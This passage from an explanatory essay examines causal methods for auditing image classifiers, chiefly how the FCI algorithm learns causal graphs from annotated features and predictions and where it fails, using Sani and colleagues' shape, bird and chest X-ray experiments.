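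Coarse features make this worse. In the earlier colour example, setting the wing colour to code 1 could mean yellow wings or blue ones, which have opposite effects on the label.

Sani and colleagues describe how Google's image-labelling service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a contactless thermometer, and "electronic device" to a similar picture with a light-skinned person. When someone crudely recoloured the dark hand in light beige, the label changed to "monocular". The recolouring clearly affected the label, but did not change it to "electronic device". It is hard to know how much of this was due to the crude edit and how much to other differences between the two pictures. Google apologised and revised the service, but denied that there was any "evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone".

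Ambiguity matters more for the size of an effect than for its existence, since one kind of stripe that changes the label would meet Woodward's condition. Without restrictions, though, the condition is too easy to meet. Pixel changes that people barely notice can fool many classifiers, and someone could hide such a change in the stripes. It would be odd to report this as an effect of wing pattern. Restricting the intervention to stripes that a natural process would produce excludes such changes.

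### Replies from causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. Much of this work also uses the cholesterol example. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts that researchers once tried to change total cholesterol with different diets, and some found that raising it increased heart disease while others found the reverse. The paper concludes that the detailed model can't be consistently transformed into one that uses total cholesterol, so anyone reasoning about the causes of heart disease has to treat LDL and HDL separately.

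*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) includes a condition against merging values that have different effects. In its version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.9 with LDL alone and 0.1 with HDL alone, so the two cases cannot share a value of total cholesterol. For birds, this condition would separate yellow wings from blue ones. It would also separate any two kinds of stripe that the classifier treats differently, and the auditor would soon run out of photographs of each kind. If the splitting continued down to single images, it would end with the sets of images that share a label, and these would not explain why the classifier assigned that label.

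*Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) instead keeps total cholesterol in the model and adds the rule that it equals the sum of HDL, LDL and a third kind, VLDL. Setting only the total is still ambiguous, because many combinations have the same sum. But if a doctor sets the total to 200, HDL to 50 and VLDL to 30, LDL has to be 120. An auditor could likewise make a change to the stripes unambiguous by specifying their width, colour and direction, provided these are the properties that matter to the classifier.

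*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), the most pessimistic of these works, considers the possibility that no causal graph is adequate. Total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated, but under one interpretation of what it means to intervene on total cholesterol, a causal arrow between them in either direction gives wrong predictions. A graph singled out by data may therefore still be wrong about interventions.

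Spirtes and Scheines are more hopeful. In their second example, a medium total leads to a 0.3 probability of heart disease however the doctor produces it, so the effect is determinate. The usual faithfulness assumption rules this case out because two different combinations have exactly the same effect, which creates an independence that the graph does not imply. Spirtes and Scheines therefore relax the assumption.

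Spirtes and Scheines also show that a search can conclude that a variable has no effect only because it assumes that manipulations are unambiguous. In their first example, HDL causes another disease, whose probability is 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. Using observations alone, such a search concludes that changing total cholesterol has no effect on this disease, but raising the total by raising HDL would make the disease more likely. When the search allows for ambiguity, it returns "can't tell". Spirtes and Scheines leave open whether a practical algorithm exists that is both correct and informative in general.

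For a classifier, the most workable solution is probably to average over a stated process. In the first cholesterol example, if the two ways of reaching the medium level occur in the same proportions as in the population, the average probability of heart disease is about 0.61. For birds, the average would cover real birds' stripes in the proportions in which they occur. This gives a definite number, but only for that mixture of stripes, and a collection with different species could give a different number.

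### A Shapley value with a feature missing

An omitted feature can also distort the contribution of a recorded one. Sani and colleagues show this for Shapley values, which divide the prediction for one image among its features. Fixing the features one at a time at their values in the image changes the average prediction. A feature's share is the change that occurs when it is fixed, averaged over all possible orders of fixing the features. SHAP is based on Shapley values.

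Their example has three numerical features. The true label influences all three, and Z₂ and Z₃ also influence Z₁. The prediction is

Ŷ = μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂

The first term is an interaction, which makes the effect of Z₁ depend on Z₃. Writing z₁ and z₃ for the values in the image, the correct share of Z₁ is

½μ₀(z₁E[Z₃] − E[Z₁Z₃] + z₁z₃ − z₃E[Z₁]) + μ₁(z₁ − E[Z₁])

If the auditor has not recorded Z₃, the calculation leaves it at its actual value in the image throughout, and the share becomes

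(z₁ − E[Z₁])(μ₀z₃ + μ₁)

For an image in which Z₁ has its average value, the formula without Z₃ gives 0, while the correct formula simplifies to −½μ₀Cov(Z₁, Z₃). Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two features rise and fall together.

Suppose that μ₀ = 2, μ₁ = 1, Z₁ averages 3, Z₃ averages 1 and their covariance is 0.5. High values of the two features tend to occur together, so their product averages 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. With neither feature fixed, the interaction term averages 2 × 3.5 = 7. Fixing Z₁ at 3 while Z₃ still varies reduces this average to 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, a change of −1. If Z₃ is already fixed, fixing Z₁ at its average changes nothing. Z₁ is fixed before Z₃ in half of the orders and after it in the other half, so the correct share is −0.5.

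The same numbers give these shares for other images:

| Z₁ in the image | Z₃ in the image | Correct share of Z₁ | Share with Z₃ omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The omission therefore does not make the share of Z₁ zero everywhere. The zero appears where Z₁ is at its average (or where μ₀z₃ + μ₁ happens to be 0), the error varies from image to image, and in the last row there is none. Subtracting the correct formula from the other gives the size of the error:

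½μ₀[(z₁ − E[Z₁])(z₃ − E[Z₃]) + Cov(Z₁, Z₃)]

Over all images, the error averages μ₀Cov(Z₁, Z₃), which is 1 here, while the correct shares average 0. Averaging over many images would therefore not remove the error.

These Shapley values describe the effects of editing the image, even though the model allows features to influence one another. For example, changing Z₂ in the bird would also change Z₁, but the calculation fixes Z₂ and leaves Z₁ with its usual distribution. Listing every feature would correct the error from omitting Z₃, but the Shapley values still would not predict what happens when the birds themselves change.

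## Learning a causal graph from features and predictions

If an auditor leaves out a feature, Shapley values can be wrong with no sign of the error. Auditors can seldom be sure they have included every feature, so Sani and colleagues use Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which learns a causal graph from a table of data and allows for any number of hidden common causes.

The auditor sends every annotated image to the classifier and adds the predicted labels to the table of annotations as one more column, Ŷ. Each row then contains an image's features and predicted label, but not its pixels or true label. FCI searches the table for conditional independences and returns a graph of the features and Ŷ, and the auditor looks at the edges that end at Ŷ. The method doesn't require new images, so a log of the classifier's past predictions would be enough if someone has annotated the same images.

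The auditor also tells FCI that Ŷ causes none of the features. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) covers this kind of constraint, in which the user sorts the variables into tiers and a later tier cannot cause an earlier one. Here the features form the first tier and Ŷ forms the second. Sani and colleagues write in their appendix that Ŷ "must be a descendant of the interpretable features". Taken literally, this would make every feature a cause before FCI is run on any data. Presumably they mean only that Ŷ cannot cause the features, since their results include features that are not causes.

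### What the edges mean

FCI outputs a partial ancestral graph, which shows only what all the causal structures compatible with the observed independences have in common. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2011) defines the marks at the two ends of each edge. An arrowhead at a variable means that this variable does not cause the one at the other end. A tail, which is a plain line end, means that it does, directly or through other variables. A circle means that the independences are compatible with either.

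Because Ŷ causes no feature, every edge between a feature Z and Ŷ has an arrowhead at Ŷ. That leaves three possible edges, or none:

| Between Z and Ŷ | What the auditor may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction | The size of the effect, whether it is direct, and often whether Z and Ŷ also share a hidden common cause |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z is not a cause of the prediction, and the two share a hidden common cause | What the hidden common cause is |
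| Z o→ Ŷ | Z is a cause, or shares a hidden common cause with Ŷ, or both | Which of these is true |
| No edge | Z and Ŷ are independent given some set of the other recorded features, possibly an empty set | Whether Z affects Ŷ through recorded features |

The last row is easy to misread, because a feature with no edge to Ŷ can still be a cause of it. For example, the earlier classifier responds only to collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis). If the table records both effusion and atelectasis, effusion and Ŷ are independent given atelectasis, and the graph has no edge between them. Effusion is still a cause in the patient, through the path effusion → atelectasis → Ŷ. Before concluding that a feature is irrelevant, the auditor has to check that no such path leads from it to Ŷ.

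A ↔ edge is evidence that a common cause is missing from the list of features, but it does not identify that cause. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) treats detecting hidden common causes and identifying them as separate aims, and identifying them requires further assumptions about how they influence the measured variables.

Colombo and colleagues also allow for selection, where a variable determines which cases enter the data. A tail at Z may then mean merely that Z influenced whether the image was in the collection. Sani and colleagues leave selection out of their analysis. That omission may not be safe with photographs, since people tend to keep the pictures in which the bird is easy to see.

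### What independences reveal about causes

Suppose A and C are each connected to B but not to each other. Ignoring hidden variables, there are four ways to draw the arrows:

A → B → C

A ← B ← C

A ← B → C

A → B ← C

In the first three graphs, A and C are associated but independent given B, so no test of independence can tell these graphs apart. In the last graph, B is a collider, a variable at which two arrowheads meet, so A and C are independent but become associated given B.

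For example, a photograph of a bird can be blurred because the bird moved or because the photographer's hand shook. Suppose these happen independently. Among blurred photographs, a shaky hand is more likely if the bird was sitting still. Knowing about one cause therefore gives information about the other, but only once we know that the photograph is blurred.

To draw conclusions about graphs from patterns like these, FCI needs two assumptions. According to the Markov assumption, once a variable's direct causes are known, the only other variables that can give more information about it are its effects. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. Together they give

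S separates A from B in the graph ⇔ A is independent of B given S

A set of variables S separates A from B if it blocks every path between them. S blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on that path, or if the path passes through a collider and S contains neither that collider nor any of its effects. The assumptions apply to the complete graph, including hidden variables, although FCI can test only recorded variables.

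### How FCI builds the graph

Colombo and colleagues set out the algorithm in steps that amount to the following:

1. Connect every pair of variables by an edge with a circle at both ends.
2. Test whether each pair is independent, first unconditionally, then given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. When a test finds independence, delete the edge and record the variables that were conditioned on as the pair's separating set.
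3. Look for triples in which A and C are each connected to B but not to each other. If B is not in the separating set of A and C, it must be a collider, so put arrowheads at B on both edges.
4. Use these provisional arrowheads to find further sets of variables that might separate a pair, and test those too. This is necessary because, with hidden variables, the only separating set may contain variables that are not neighbours of either member of the pair. Then erase the arrowheads and repeat step 3 on the reduced graph.
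5. Apply ten further rules that replace circles with arrowheads or tails wherever only one of them is possible.

One of the rules in step 5 is especially useful for explaining a classifier. Suppose the edge between A and B has an arrowhead at B, and B is in the separating set of A and C. Then B is not a collider, so the edge between B and C cannot also have an arrowhead at B. It must have a tail there, which makes B a cause of C.

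Wherever a circle remains in the final graph, the independences cannot determine the mark, because at least one compatible structure has a tail there and at least one has an arrowhead.

FCI can be slow. Colombo and colleagues consider step 4 infeasible when the sets of candidate variables have more than about 30 members. They developed a faster version, Really Fast Causal Inference (RFCI), which replaces step 4 with a few tests on small sets. RFCI may keep some edges that FCI would delete, but with enough data its arrowheads and tails are still correct.

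### A classifier of simple shapes

Sani and colleagues tested the procedure on a classifier whose workings they knew. Their artificial images contain some combination of circles (C), triangles (T), horizontal bars (H) and vertical bars (V). To build the classifier, they first trained a neural network to detect each shape, using 2,500 images in which a coin flip decided whether each shape was present. On 500 other images, it was right about every circle and vertical bar, 99.6 per cent of the horizontal bars and 97.8 per cent of the triangles. They then fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, to predict a yes-or-no behaviour from the detected shapes.

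Each shape in the formula counts as 1 if the network detects it and 0 otherwise. With rounded coefficients, the formula is

score = −1.825 + 0.090 C + 1.560 H + 0.074 T + 1.279 V

The classifier predicts Ŷ = 1 when the score is above 0, which is when the probability is above one half. These are the possible scores with neither a circle nor a triangle, and with both:

| Bars detected | No circle or triangle | Circle and triangle | Ŷ |
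|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.825 | −1.661 | 0 |
| Vertical only | −0.546 | −0.381 | 0 |
| Horizontal only | −0.265 | −0.100 | 0 |
| Both | 1.015 | 1.179 | 1 |

Circles and triangles never move the score across 0, so the classifier predicts 1 exactly when it detects both bars. Drawing a triangle does not change the label unless it interferes with the detection of a bar. But a triangle does have a small effect on the probability, raising it from about 73 to 75 per cent when both bars are present and there is no circle.

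In the images that Sani and colleagues used to test FCI, circles and horizontal bars both influence whether there is a triangle. With the probabilities they published, and assuming perfect detection, Ŷ is 1 in about 62 per cent of images with a triangle and 22 per cent of those without. The difference of 40 percentage points is entirely due to the other shapes. Someone explaining the classifier by association would probably list triangles among the main reasons for its predictions.

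An auditor who had recorded both bars could easily discover the mistake. The bars determine the label, so triangles and Ŷ are independent given the bars, and FCI deletes the edge between them. Sani and colleagues made the problem harder by withholding H, so that FCI saw only circles, triangles, vertical bars and predictions. Horizontal bars then became a hidden common cause of triangles and Ŷ:

C → T ← H → Ŷ

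### How circles rule out triangles

FCI can still rule out triangles as a cause because the table includes circles. Circles influence triangles, so if triangles influenced the label, circles would too, and would normally be associated with it. But circles (C) and the label (Ŷ) are independent.

FCI reaches this conclusion in three steps. It deletes the edge between C and Ŷ, with an empty separating set. The edge between C and T remains because circles influence triangles, and the edge between T and Ŷ remains because neither circles nor vertical bars account for their association. T is now connected to both C and Ŷ, which are not connected to each other, and it is not in their separating set. It must therefore be a collider:

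C o→ T ←o Ŷ

The auditor's constraint then replaces the circle at Ŷ with an arrowhead, which gives T ↔ Ŷ. This edge means that neither triangles nor the prediction causes the other, and that they share a cause outside the table.

The published probabilities also show the association that a collider should produce. Among images with a triangle, Ŷ is 1 in about 55 per cent of those with a circle and 67 per cent of those without. When a triangle appears without a circle to account for it, a horizontal bar is more likely to be present, and so Ŷ is more likely to be 1.

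This reasoning requires circles to be in the table. Without them, T and Ŷ would still be associated, but no recorded variable would both influence triangles and be independent of the label. The association could then be due to triangles affecting the prediction, a hidden common cause or both, so FCI would return T o→ Ŷ. An auditor can therefore rule out a feature as a cause only after recording something suitable about the feature's own causes, which in this simulation means a shape that has nothing to do with the classifier.

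The earlier version of the paper has a similar simulation with rectangles (R) instead of triangles. Vertical bars (V) and circles cause the behaviour, horizontal bars and circles influence rectangles, and Sani and colleagues withheld the circles. Under their equations, images with a horizontal bar are less likely to have a vertical one, so the behaviour occurs in about 69 per cent of images with a horizontal bar and 81 per cent of those without. This contradicts their statement that horizontal bars would be independent of the behaviour. But the two are independent given vertical bars, so the separating set is {V} instead of the empty set. It still does not contain R, which makes R a collider, and FCI correctly returned R ↔ Ŷ.

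### From a possible cause to a definite one

For vertical bars, FCI returns V o→ Ŷ. The circle remains even though V causes Ŷ, because the recorded independences do not rule out a hidden common cause that would produce the same association.

A tail at V requires another recorded variable, W, that is associated with V, is not caused by V, and is independent of Ŷ given V. The edge from W then has an arrowhead at V, and V is not a collider, so the rule in step 5 makes the edge to the prediction V → Ŷ.

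Neither of the other recorded shapes can serve as W, because circles are independent of the label without conditioning on V, and triangles remain associated with the label given V. But suppose two programs had drawn the images, one drawing vertical bars more often, and the auditor had recorded which program drew each image. If the program were independent of the label given V, FCI could conclude that V is a cause.

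This independence would also rule out a hidden common cause of V and Ŷ. If there were one, V would be a collider between that cause and the program, so conditioning on V would associate the program with the hidden cause, and therefore with the label. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, use the same reasoning to show that FCI can sometimes exclude hidden common causes as well as detect them.

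The earlier example of the cars and bicycles comes close to meeting these conditions. Classifier A responds only to bicycles, and cars are independent of its predictions given bicycles. From these three variables, FCI would produce

car o–o bicycle o→ Ŷ

Bicycles are not yet a definite cause, because the independences allow for a structure in which bicycles cause cars and share a hidden common cause with Ŷ. If the auditor tells FCI that neither vehicle causes the other, there has to be an arrowhead at "bicycle" on the edge from "car". The graph then becomes

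car ↔ bicycle → Ŷ

Sani and colleagues say that an auditor can add knowledge of this kind, and stress that the strength of the conclusions depends on it. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes how to supply it to FCI, as marks that an edge must or must not have. If an auditor adds nothing beyond the constraint on Ŷ, the resulting graph may have only o→ edges. Such an analysis would give the auditor only a list of possible causes of the predictions, though Sani and colleagues would not call it a failure.

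### When the table records the annotation

So far, the table has contained accurate records of the shapes. For real photographs, it contains people's annotations, and mistakes in them affect FCI differently than they affect other methods.

In the previous section, workers mislabelled bicycles in 10 per cent of the photographs, so cars appeared to matter even with the bicycle annotation held fixed. With the same data, FCI would keep the edge between cars and Ŷ but return car o→ Ŷ. This result is less informative than before but still correct, because the real bicycles are now a hidden variable and the place of the photograph is a common cause of the cars and the prediction.

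However, the table might also contain something that affects the annotation but not the photograph, such as the identity of the worker. Some workers mark bicycles more readily than others, and if they receive photographs at random, the worker is independent of the prediction. The graph for classifier A is then

worker → annotation ← bicycle → Ŷ

This has the same form as the graph with circles and triangles, so FCI would return annotation ↔ Ŷ. That edge is correct for the annotation, which causes nothing and shares a hidden common cause with Ŷ, the bicycle itself. But an auditor who takes the edge to be about bicycles will wrongly conclude that they don't cause the prediction, when they are the only feature this classifier uses.

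This can happen even if the table has no column for the worker. Suppose the same workers also annotate a feature unrelated to both bicycles and the prediction, and those who readily mark one feature readily mark the other. The annotation of the unrelated feature can then take the worker's place in the graph. An auditor should therefore check how reliable a feature's annotations are before concluding from a ↔ edge that the feature is not a cause.

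### Causes that leave no trace

FCI's output becomes correct as the number of images grows if the Markov and faithfulness assumptions hold, the images are independent draws from one population, and the conditional independence tests also become correct as the sample grows. Faithfulness is the assumption most likely to fail with a classifier.

FCI would miss both causes of the predictions made by the earlier classifier, which predicts "sparrow" for streaked birds in bright light and plain birds in dim light, even if the auditor had recorded both features. If streaked and plain birds are equally common, and half the photographs of each are dim, each feature by itself is independent of Ŷ. FCI therefore deletes the edges between both features and Ŷ in its first round of tests, without ever testing the features together.

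That example needs exact proportions. An approximate cancellation is more likely in practice, and with limited data it can do just as much damage. Suppose a classifier's score for "gull" rises with the breadth of the wings and falls with body size, and birds with broad wings tend to be larger. In standardised units, the invented effects are:

| Cause | Effect | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Wing breadth | Score | 0.30 |
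| Wing breadth | Body size | 0.60 |
| Body size | Score | −0.48 |

The correlation between wing breadth and the score is 0.30 + 0.60 × (−0.48) = 0.012. At the usual significance level of 0.05, an auditor would need about 27,000 photographs to have a 50% chance of detecting it. With fewer, FCI will probably treat wing breadth and the score as independent, delete the edge between them, and record an empty separating set.

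The mistake then spreads to body size. This feature is still connected to both wing breadth and the score, which are no longer connected to each other, and it is not in their separating set. FCI therefore treats it as a collider and returns

wing breadth o→ body size ↔ score

In one case, a single missed correlation led FCI to rule out body size as a cause and remove the edge from wing breadth, although both features affect the score. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that one wrong test can likewise affect the entire structure in the closely related PC algorithm.

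Near-violations like this make the large-sample guarantee weaker than it looks. If the effects satisfy faithfulness, enough data will eventually reveal the correlation. But the closer the effects are to cancelling, the more data this takes, so no single sample size is enough for all cases. Glymour and colleagues therefore call the guarantee only "pointwise", and note that it provides neither error probabilities for a finite sample nor confidence intervals for the graph. Researchers who want some measure of stability often rerun the algorithm on resampled data, as Sani and colleagues did with their real images.

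### Weak tests and repeated tests

FCI treats two variables as independent, and deletes the edge between them, when a statistical test does not find an association. Most tests also give this result when the evidence is inconclusive, so a shortage of data tends to remove causes from the graph.

FCI is also more likely to delete a real edge because it tests each edge repeatedly and removes it after a single finding of independence. If each test had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real dependence, and ten such tests were independent of one another, the edge would survive all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. Real tests share the same data and so are not independent, but the risk still grows with their number. Colombo and colleagues add that tests with many conditioning variables have low power, a problem that Sani and colleagues tried to reduce by merging their bird attributes.

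An auditor can make the deletion of edges less likely by raising the significance level, but this also retains more edges that don't belong. Sani and colleagues used a level of 0.005 for the shapes. An auditor can also limit the number of conditioning variables, as Sani and colleagues did for the birds. Colombo and colleagues describe an existing version of FCI with such a limit, called Anytime FCI. Its arrowheads and tails remain correct in principle, but the graph may keep some edges that only a larger conditioning set would have removed.

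According to Colombo and colleagues, FCI also tends to find too many colliders in finite samples. In an audit, an extra collider can wrongly rule out a possible cause. They propose a conservative version that looks for every separating set among the neighbours of the two outer variables in a triple, and makes the middle variable a collider only if none of these sets contains it.

With the shapes, the conservative version would also test whether circles and the label are independent given triangles. They are dependent, since the label's frequency is 55 per cent with a circle and 67 per cent without. But with about 260 triangles of each kind, a test at the 0.005 significance level has only an even chance of detecting this difference. If it misses the difference, the algorithm finds one separating set that contains T and one that does not, so it leaves the edge as T o→ Ŷ, which is inconclusive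 but not false. The precaution would not help with the gulls. Wing breadth and the score are clearly associated given body size, so the only separating set is the empty one and the false collider would remain.

The order of the columns can affect the output too. Deleting an edge during a round of tests changes which neighbours FCI conditions on for the remaining pairs, so two auditors with the same data but different column orders could get different graphs. "Stable" versions avoid this by updating the list of neighbours only at the end of each round.

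### No test works for every distribution

Even with more data and a better algorithm, we would still have to choose a test of conditional independence. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no such test is reliable for all distributions. Suppose a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5 per cent of the time for every distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z. Then, for any distribution in which they are dependent given Z, it detects the dependence at most 5 per cent of the time, which is no better than reporting dependence at random in one case out of twenty.

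The theorem requires Z to be continuous, like a measurement of brightness. The difficulty, roughly, is that a number with unlimited decimal places can hold a great deal of information. The later digits of the brightness could in principle encode both wing shape and the classifier's label. The two would then be independent given the exact brightness, but they would look associated to anyone who did not know the code, even among photographs of almost the same brightness. A test that must never mistake such a case for dependence can hardly ever report dependence.

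Shah and Peters argue that every useful test relies on some assumption about how X and Y depend on Z, and that the user should be able to judge whether it is reasonable. For example, it is reasonable to assume that brightness does not contain a secret code. Their own test predicts X from Z and Y from Z by regression, then checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. It is valid if both regressions are accurate enough, with the product of their mean squared errors shrinking faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. The user can choose any regression method that suits the data. However, the test measures only average covariance, so it can miss a dependence that is positive for some values of Z and negative for others.

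The theorem does not cover the shapes or the coded bird features. When Z has only a few values, a tester can examine each value separately and combine the results, and Shah and Peters point out that unconditional independence can be tested without such assumptions. Coding a continuous feature into groups avoids the theorem but changes which independence is tested. Wing shape and the label may be independent given the exact brightness but still associated within the group "dim", because some dim photographs are darker than others. FCI would then keep an edge that it should have deleted. It would be correct to treat the exact brightness as a hidden common cause, but the benefit of recording brightness would be lost.

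### How well FCI performs

Researchers mostly evaluate these algorithms on simulated data, for which they know the true graph. Colombo and colleagues found that FCI and its faster versions made similar numbers of errors in their simulations, so RFCI's main advantage was speed. Glymour and colleagues report that GFCI, which first looks for a graph that fits the data well and then applies FCI's tests and rules, was more accurate than FCI in many simulations. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) argues that GFCI is still vulnerable to repeated testing and to near-violations of faithfulness. It proposes relying more on the search for a well-fitting graph, testing only where needed, and checking at each stage that the graph is a valid partial ancestral graph.

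*LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2026) compares FCI with a new method, PCG-CD, on graphs with five recorded variables and one hidden one, using 20 datasets at each sample size (200, 500 and 1,000). PCG-CD scored between 0.73 and 0.77 for recovering directed edges, and did better than FCI at every size. For hidden common causes, it did better than FCI under the standard scoring, but worse when partly oriented edges counted in FCI's favour.

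These scores are hard to interpret because FCI leaves an edge undecided, marked with a circle, when the independences do not determine it. Counting every circle as a miss will favour methods that decide every edge, which they can do only by making further assumptions. For an auditor, wrongly ruling out a feature as a cause is usually worse than leaving it undecided, but a single score for recovered edges does not distinguish the two outcomes. The datasets are also easy in one respect, because they have only about a fifth as many variables as a table of bird features.

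Experiments on real systems are a more convincing check, but they are less common. Glymour and colleagues describe a search for genes that affect when thale cress flowers. The researchers had measurements of 21,326 genes in only 47 samples. They ran the PC algorithm, which assumes no hidden common causes, on 100 random halves of the data and ranked the genes by estimated effect. Five of the top 25 were already known to affect flowering time. The researchers were able to grow and test mutants for nine of the others, and found that four of those nine genes also affect it.

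## What the method found for a bird classifier and a chest X-ray classifier

Sani and colleagues could check FCI's results on their artificial images because they already knew that the classifier responded only to bars. They then applied the same procedure to two classifiers of real images, one for birds and one for chest X-rays. Nobody knew in advance which features these classifiers used.

### Nine groups of birds

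CUB has only about 60 photographs of each species, which is few for training a network. Sani and colleagues therefore put 93 of the 200 species into nine groups (flycatchers, gulls, kingfishers, sparrows, terns, vireos, warblers, woodpeckers and wrens) and left out the rest. These groups contained 5,514 photographs, with far more of warblers or sparrows than of kingfishers. They then thinned out the larger groups, which left 3,538 photographs.

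The bird classifier was ResNet18, an 18-layer neural network already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of everyday photographs. After further training on the birds, it named the right group for 86.57 per cent of the test photographs, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing.

They then ran FCI on the table of merged features and predicted groups, using a chi-squared test at a significance level of 0.05 and holding at most four features fixed in each test.

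To see how stable the graph was, they used the bootstrap, which means drawing 3,538 rows at random from the table and putting each row back before drawing the next. Some photographs then appear several times in the new table and others not at all. They made 50 such replicates, ran FCI on each, and calculated for every feature

edge stability of Z = replicates with Z → Ŷ or Z o→ Ŷ / all replicates

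Suppose the 50 graphs contain Z → Ŷ 5 times, Z o→ Ŷ 35 times, Z ↔ Ŷ 6 times and no edge 4 times. The first two kinds of edge count towards the stability of Z, which is therefore 40/50, or 80 per cent. This does not mean that Z has an 80 per cent probability of being a cause, because 35 of those 40 edges are o→, which FCI also returns when a feature and the prediction only share a hidden common cause. Stability also does not measure the size of an effect, since a weak cause can have a very stable edge.

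The most stable features were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. Wing colour was not stable. Single runs can give quite different results. One graph in the 2023 version of Sani and colleagues' paper connects the prediction to wing shape, wing pattern and the colours of the throat, underparts and upper tail, but not to tail shape.

The nine groups may partly explain the result for colour. The warblers include the yellow warbler, the blue cerulean warbler and the black-and-white warbler, so colour is a poor guide to whether a bird is a warbler. A classifier that had to tell these species apart would probably depend on colour much more. The coarse colour codes are a separate problem, and refining them would not solve this one.

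### 239 chest X-rays

The X-rays came from ChestX-ray8, a collection of 108,948 frontal images from 32,217 patients, with the radiologists' written reports. Sani and colleagues took the 120 images in which a radiologist had marked pneumonia and drew 120 controls at random from the images whose reports gave "no findings". They excluded one control because of missing information.

The features were seven findings that a program extracted from the reports: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), fluid around the lung (effusion), air around the lung (pneumothorax), infiltration, mass and nodule. Each feature was 1 if the report mentioned the finding and 0 otherwise.

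ResNet18 classified 41 of the 55 test images correctly (74.55 per cent). With so few images, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere between about 62 and 84 per cent. Sani and colleagues made 100 bootstrap replicates and used a significance level of 0.01. They did not need to limit how many features FCI held fixed, because there were only seven, all yes-or-no.

Atelectasis, infiltration and effusion were the stable possible causes. Some replicates supported the stronger conclusion that they are definite causes, because their edges to the prediction were → instead of o→. Sani and colleagues call the result reassuring because all three conditions are clinically relevant in patients with pneumonia.

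### The comparison with LIME and SHAP

Sani and colleagues also explained some of the same predictions with LIME and SHAP. LIME divides an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, hides various combinations of patches, and records the classifier's output for each combination. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which patches are visible. In the resulting pictures, green patches count towards the predicted label and red patches count against it. SHAP assigns Shapley values to parts of the image separately for each possible label, so one bird photograph yields nine maps.

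Neither LIME nor SHAP maps can separate wing shape from wing pattern. This is a limitation, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because LIME and SHAP explain predictions for individual images, not how the classifier treats terns in general.

They also have two advantages over FCI. First, hiding a patch is an intervention, so LIME does not attribute an effect to the wings just because wings are correlated with bills, though it may attribute to them an effect of the unnatural grey patch. Second, a map can show that the classifier is using twigs in the background. FCI could at best indicate that something is missing, because all 26 features in the table describe the bird.

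FCI can distinguish wing shape from wing pattern only because the annotators recorded them separately. Any method that used the same table could also distinguish them, including an ordinary regression of the predicted group on the 26 features. A regression would be a fairer comparison, because it addresses the same type-level question with the same data. If it ranked the features as FCI does, the search for a causal graph would have added little. The two methods would have disagreed on the artificial shapes, since triangles were strongly associated with the prediction without causing it.

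LIME and SHAP also have to send the classifier altered images, which FCI does not.

### Different answers in different versions

The features that Sani and colleagues single out for the birds have changed since they first posted the paper:

| Version | Replicates | Significance level | Most stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40 | 0.00001 | Size, bill length, bill shape, eye colour |
| 2023 | 50 | 0.00001 | Size, eye colour, bill shape |
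| 2025 | 50 | 0.05 | Wing shape, wing pattern, tail shape |

The number of photographs and the test accuracy are the same in all three, so this is presumably the same classifier. The 2023 version is also inconsistent, because the caption to its bird graph lists wing shape and wing pattern as the most stable causes.

The significance level is an obvious possible cause, although other parts of the analysis may also have changed. At 0.05, FCI keeps edges that it would delete at 0.00001, which could explain why wing shape and tail shape gained support. The loss of size from the list is less easily explained, but one possibility is that each feature kept more neighbours and so went through more tests that could rule it out. An auditor who had read only the 2020 version would have reported that the classifier probably looks at size and bills, while an auditor with the 2025 version would report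 wings and tails.

The percentages in the 2020 version suggest another problem. Size had a stability of 82.5 per cent, bill length and bill shape 62.5 per cent, and eye colour 57.5 per cent. The other 22 features, from wing shape to leg colour, all had exactly 52.5 per cent, or 21 of the 40 replicates. It is unlikely that 22 features tied by chance. More likely, FCI connected every feature to the prediction in the same 21 replicates. If so, more than half of the replicates did not discriminate between features, and eye colour ranked above leg colour because of only two replicates. Even with 50 replicates, a stability near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences in rank mean very little.

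The X-ray result looks steadier. Atelectasis, infiltration and effusion were the stable features in 2023, at a significance level of 0.05, and again in 2025, at 0.01. But both runs used the same images, and there was probably a fault in how those images were chosen, which comparing the runs cannot reveal.

The objections that follow are inferences from the published set-up, not findings of Sani and colleagues, and the figures in them are rough calculations.

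### Almost empty tables

With four five-valued features held fixed, the bird photographs average fewer than six per combination. The chi-squared test has to divide each of these small groups again, by the feature it is testing and by the predicted label. Wing shape has six codes, including "missing", and there are nine labels, so every combination needs its own table of 54 cells:

| Features held fixed | Combinations | Average photographs per cell |
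|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 66 |
| 1 | 5 | 13 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 625 | 0.1 |

A common rule of thumb is that each cell should have an expected count of at least five. The average expected count falls below this once a test holds two features fixed. Real photographs are spread unevenly across combinations of features, so common combinations have more photographs than average and many others have none.

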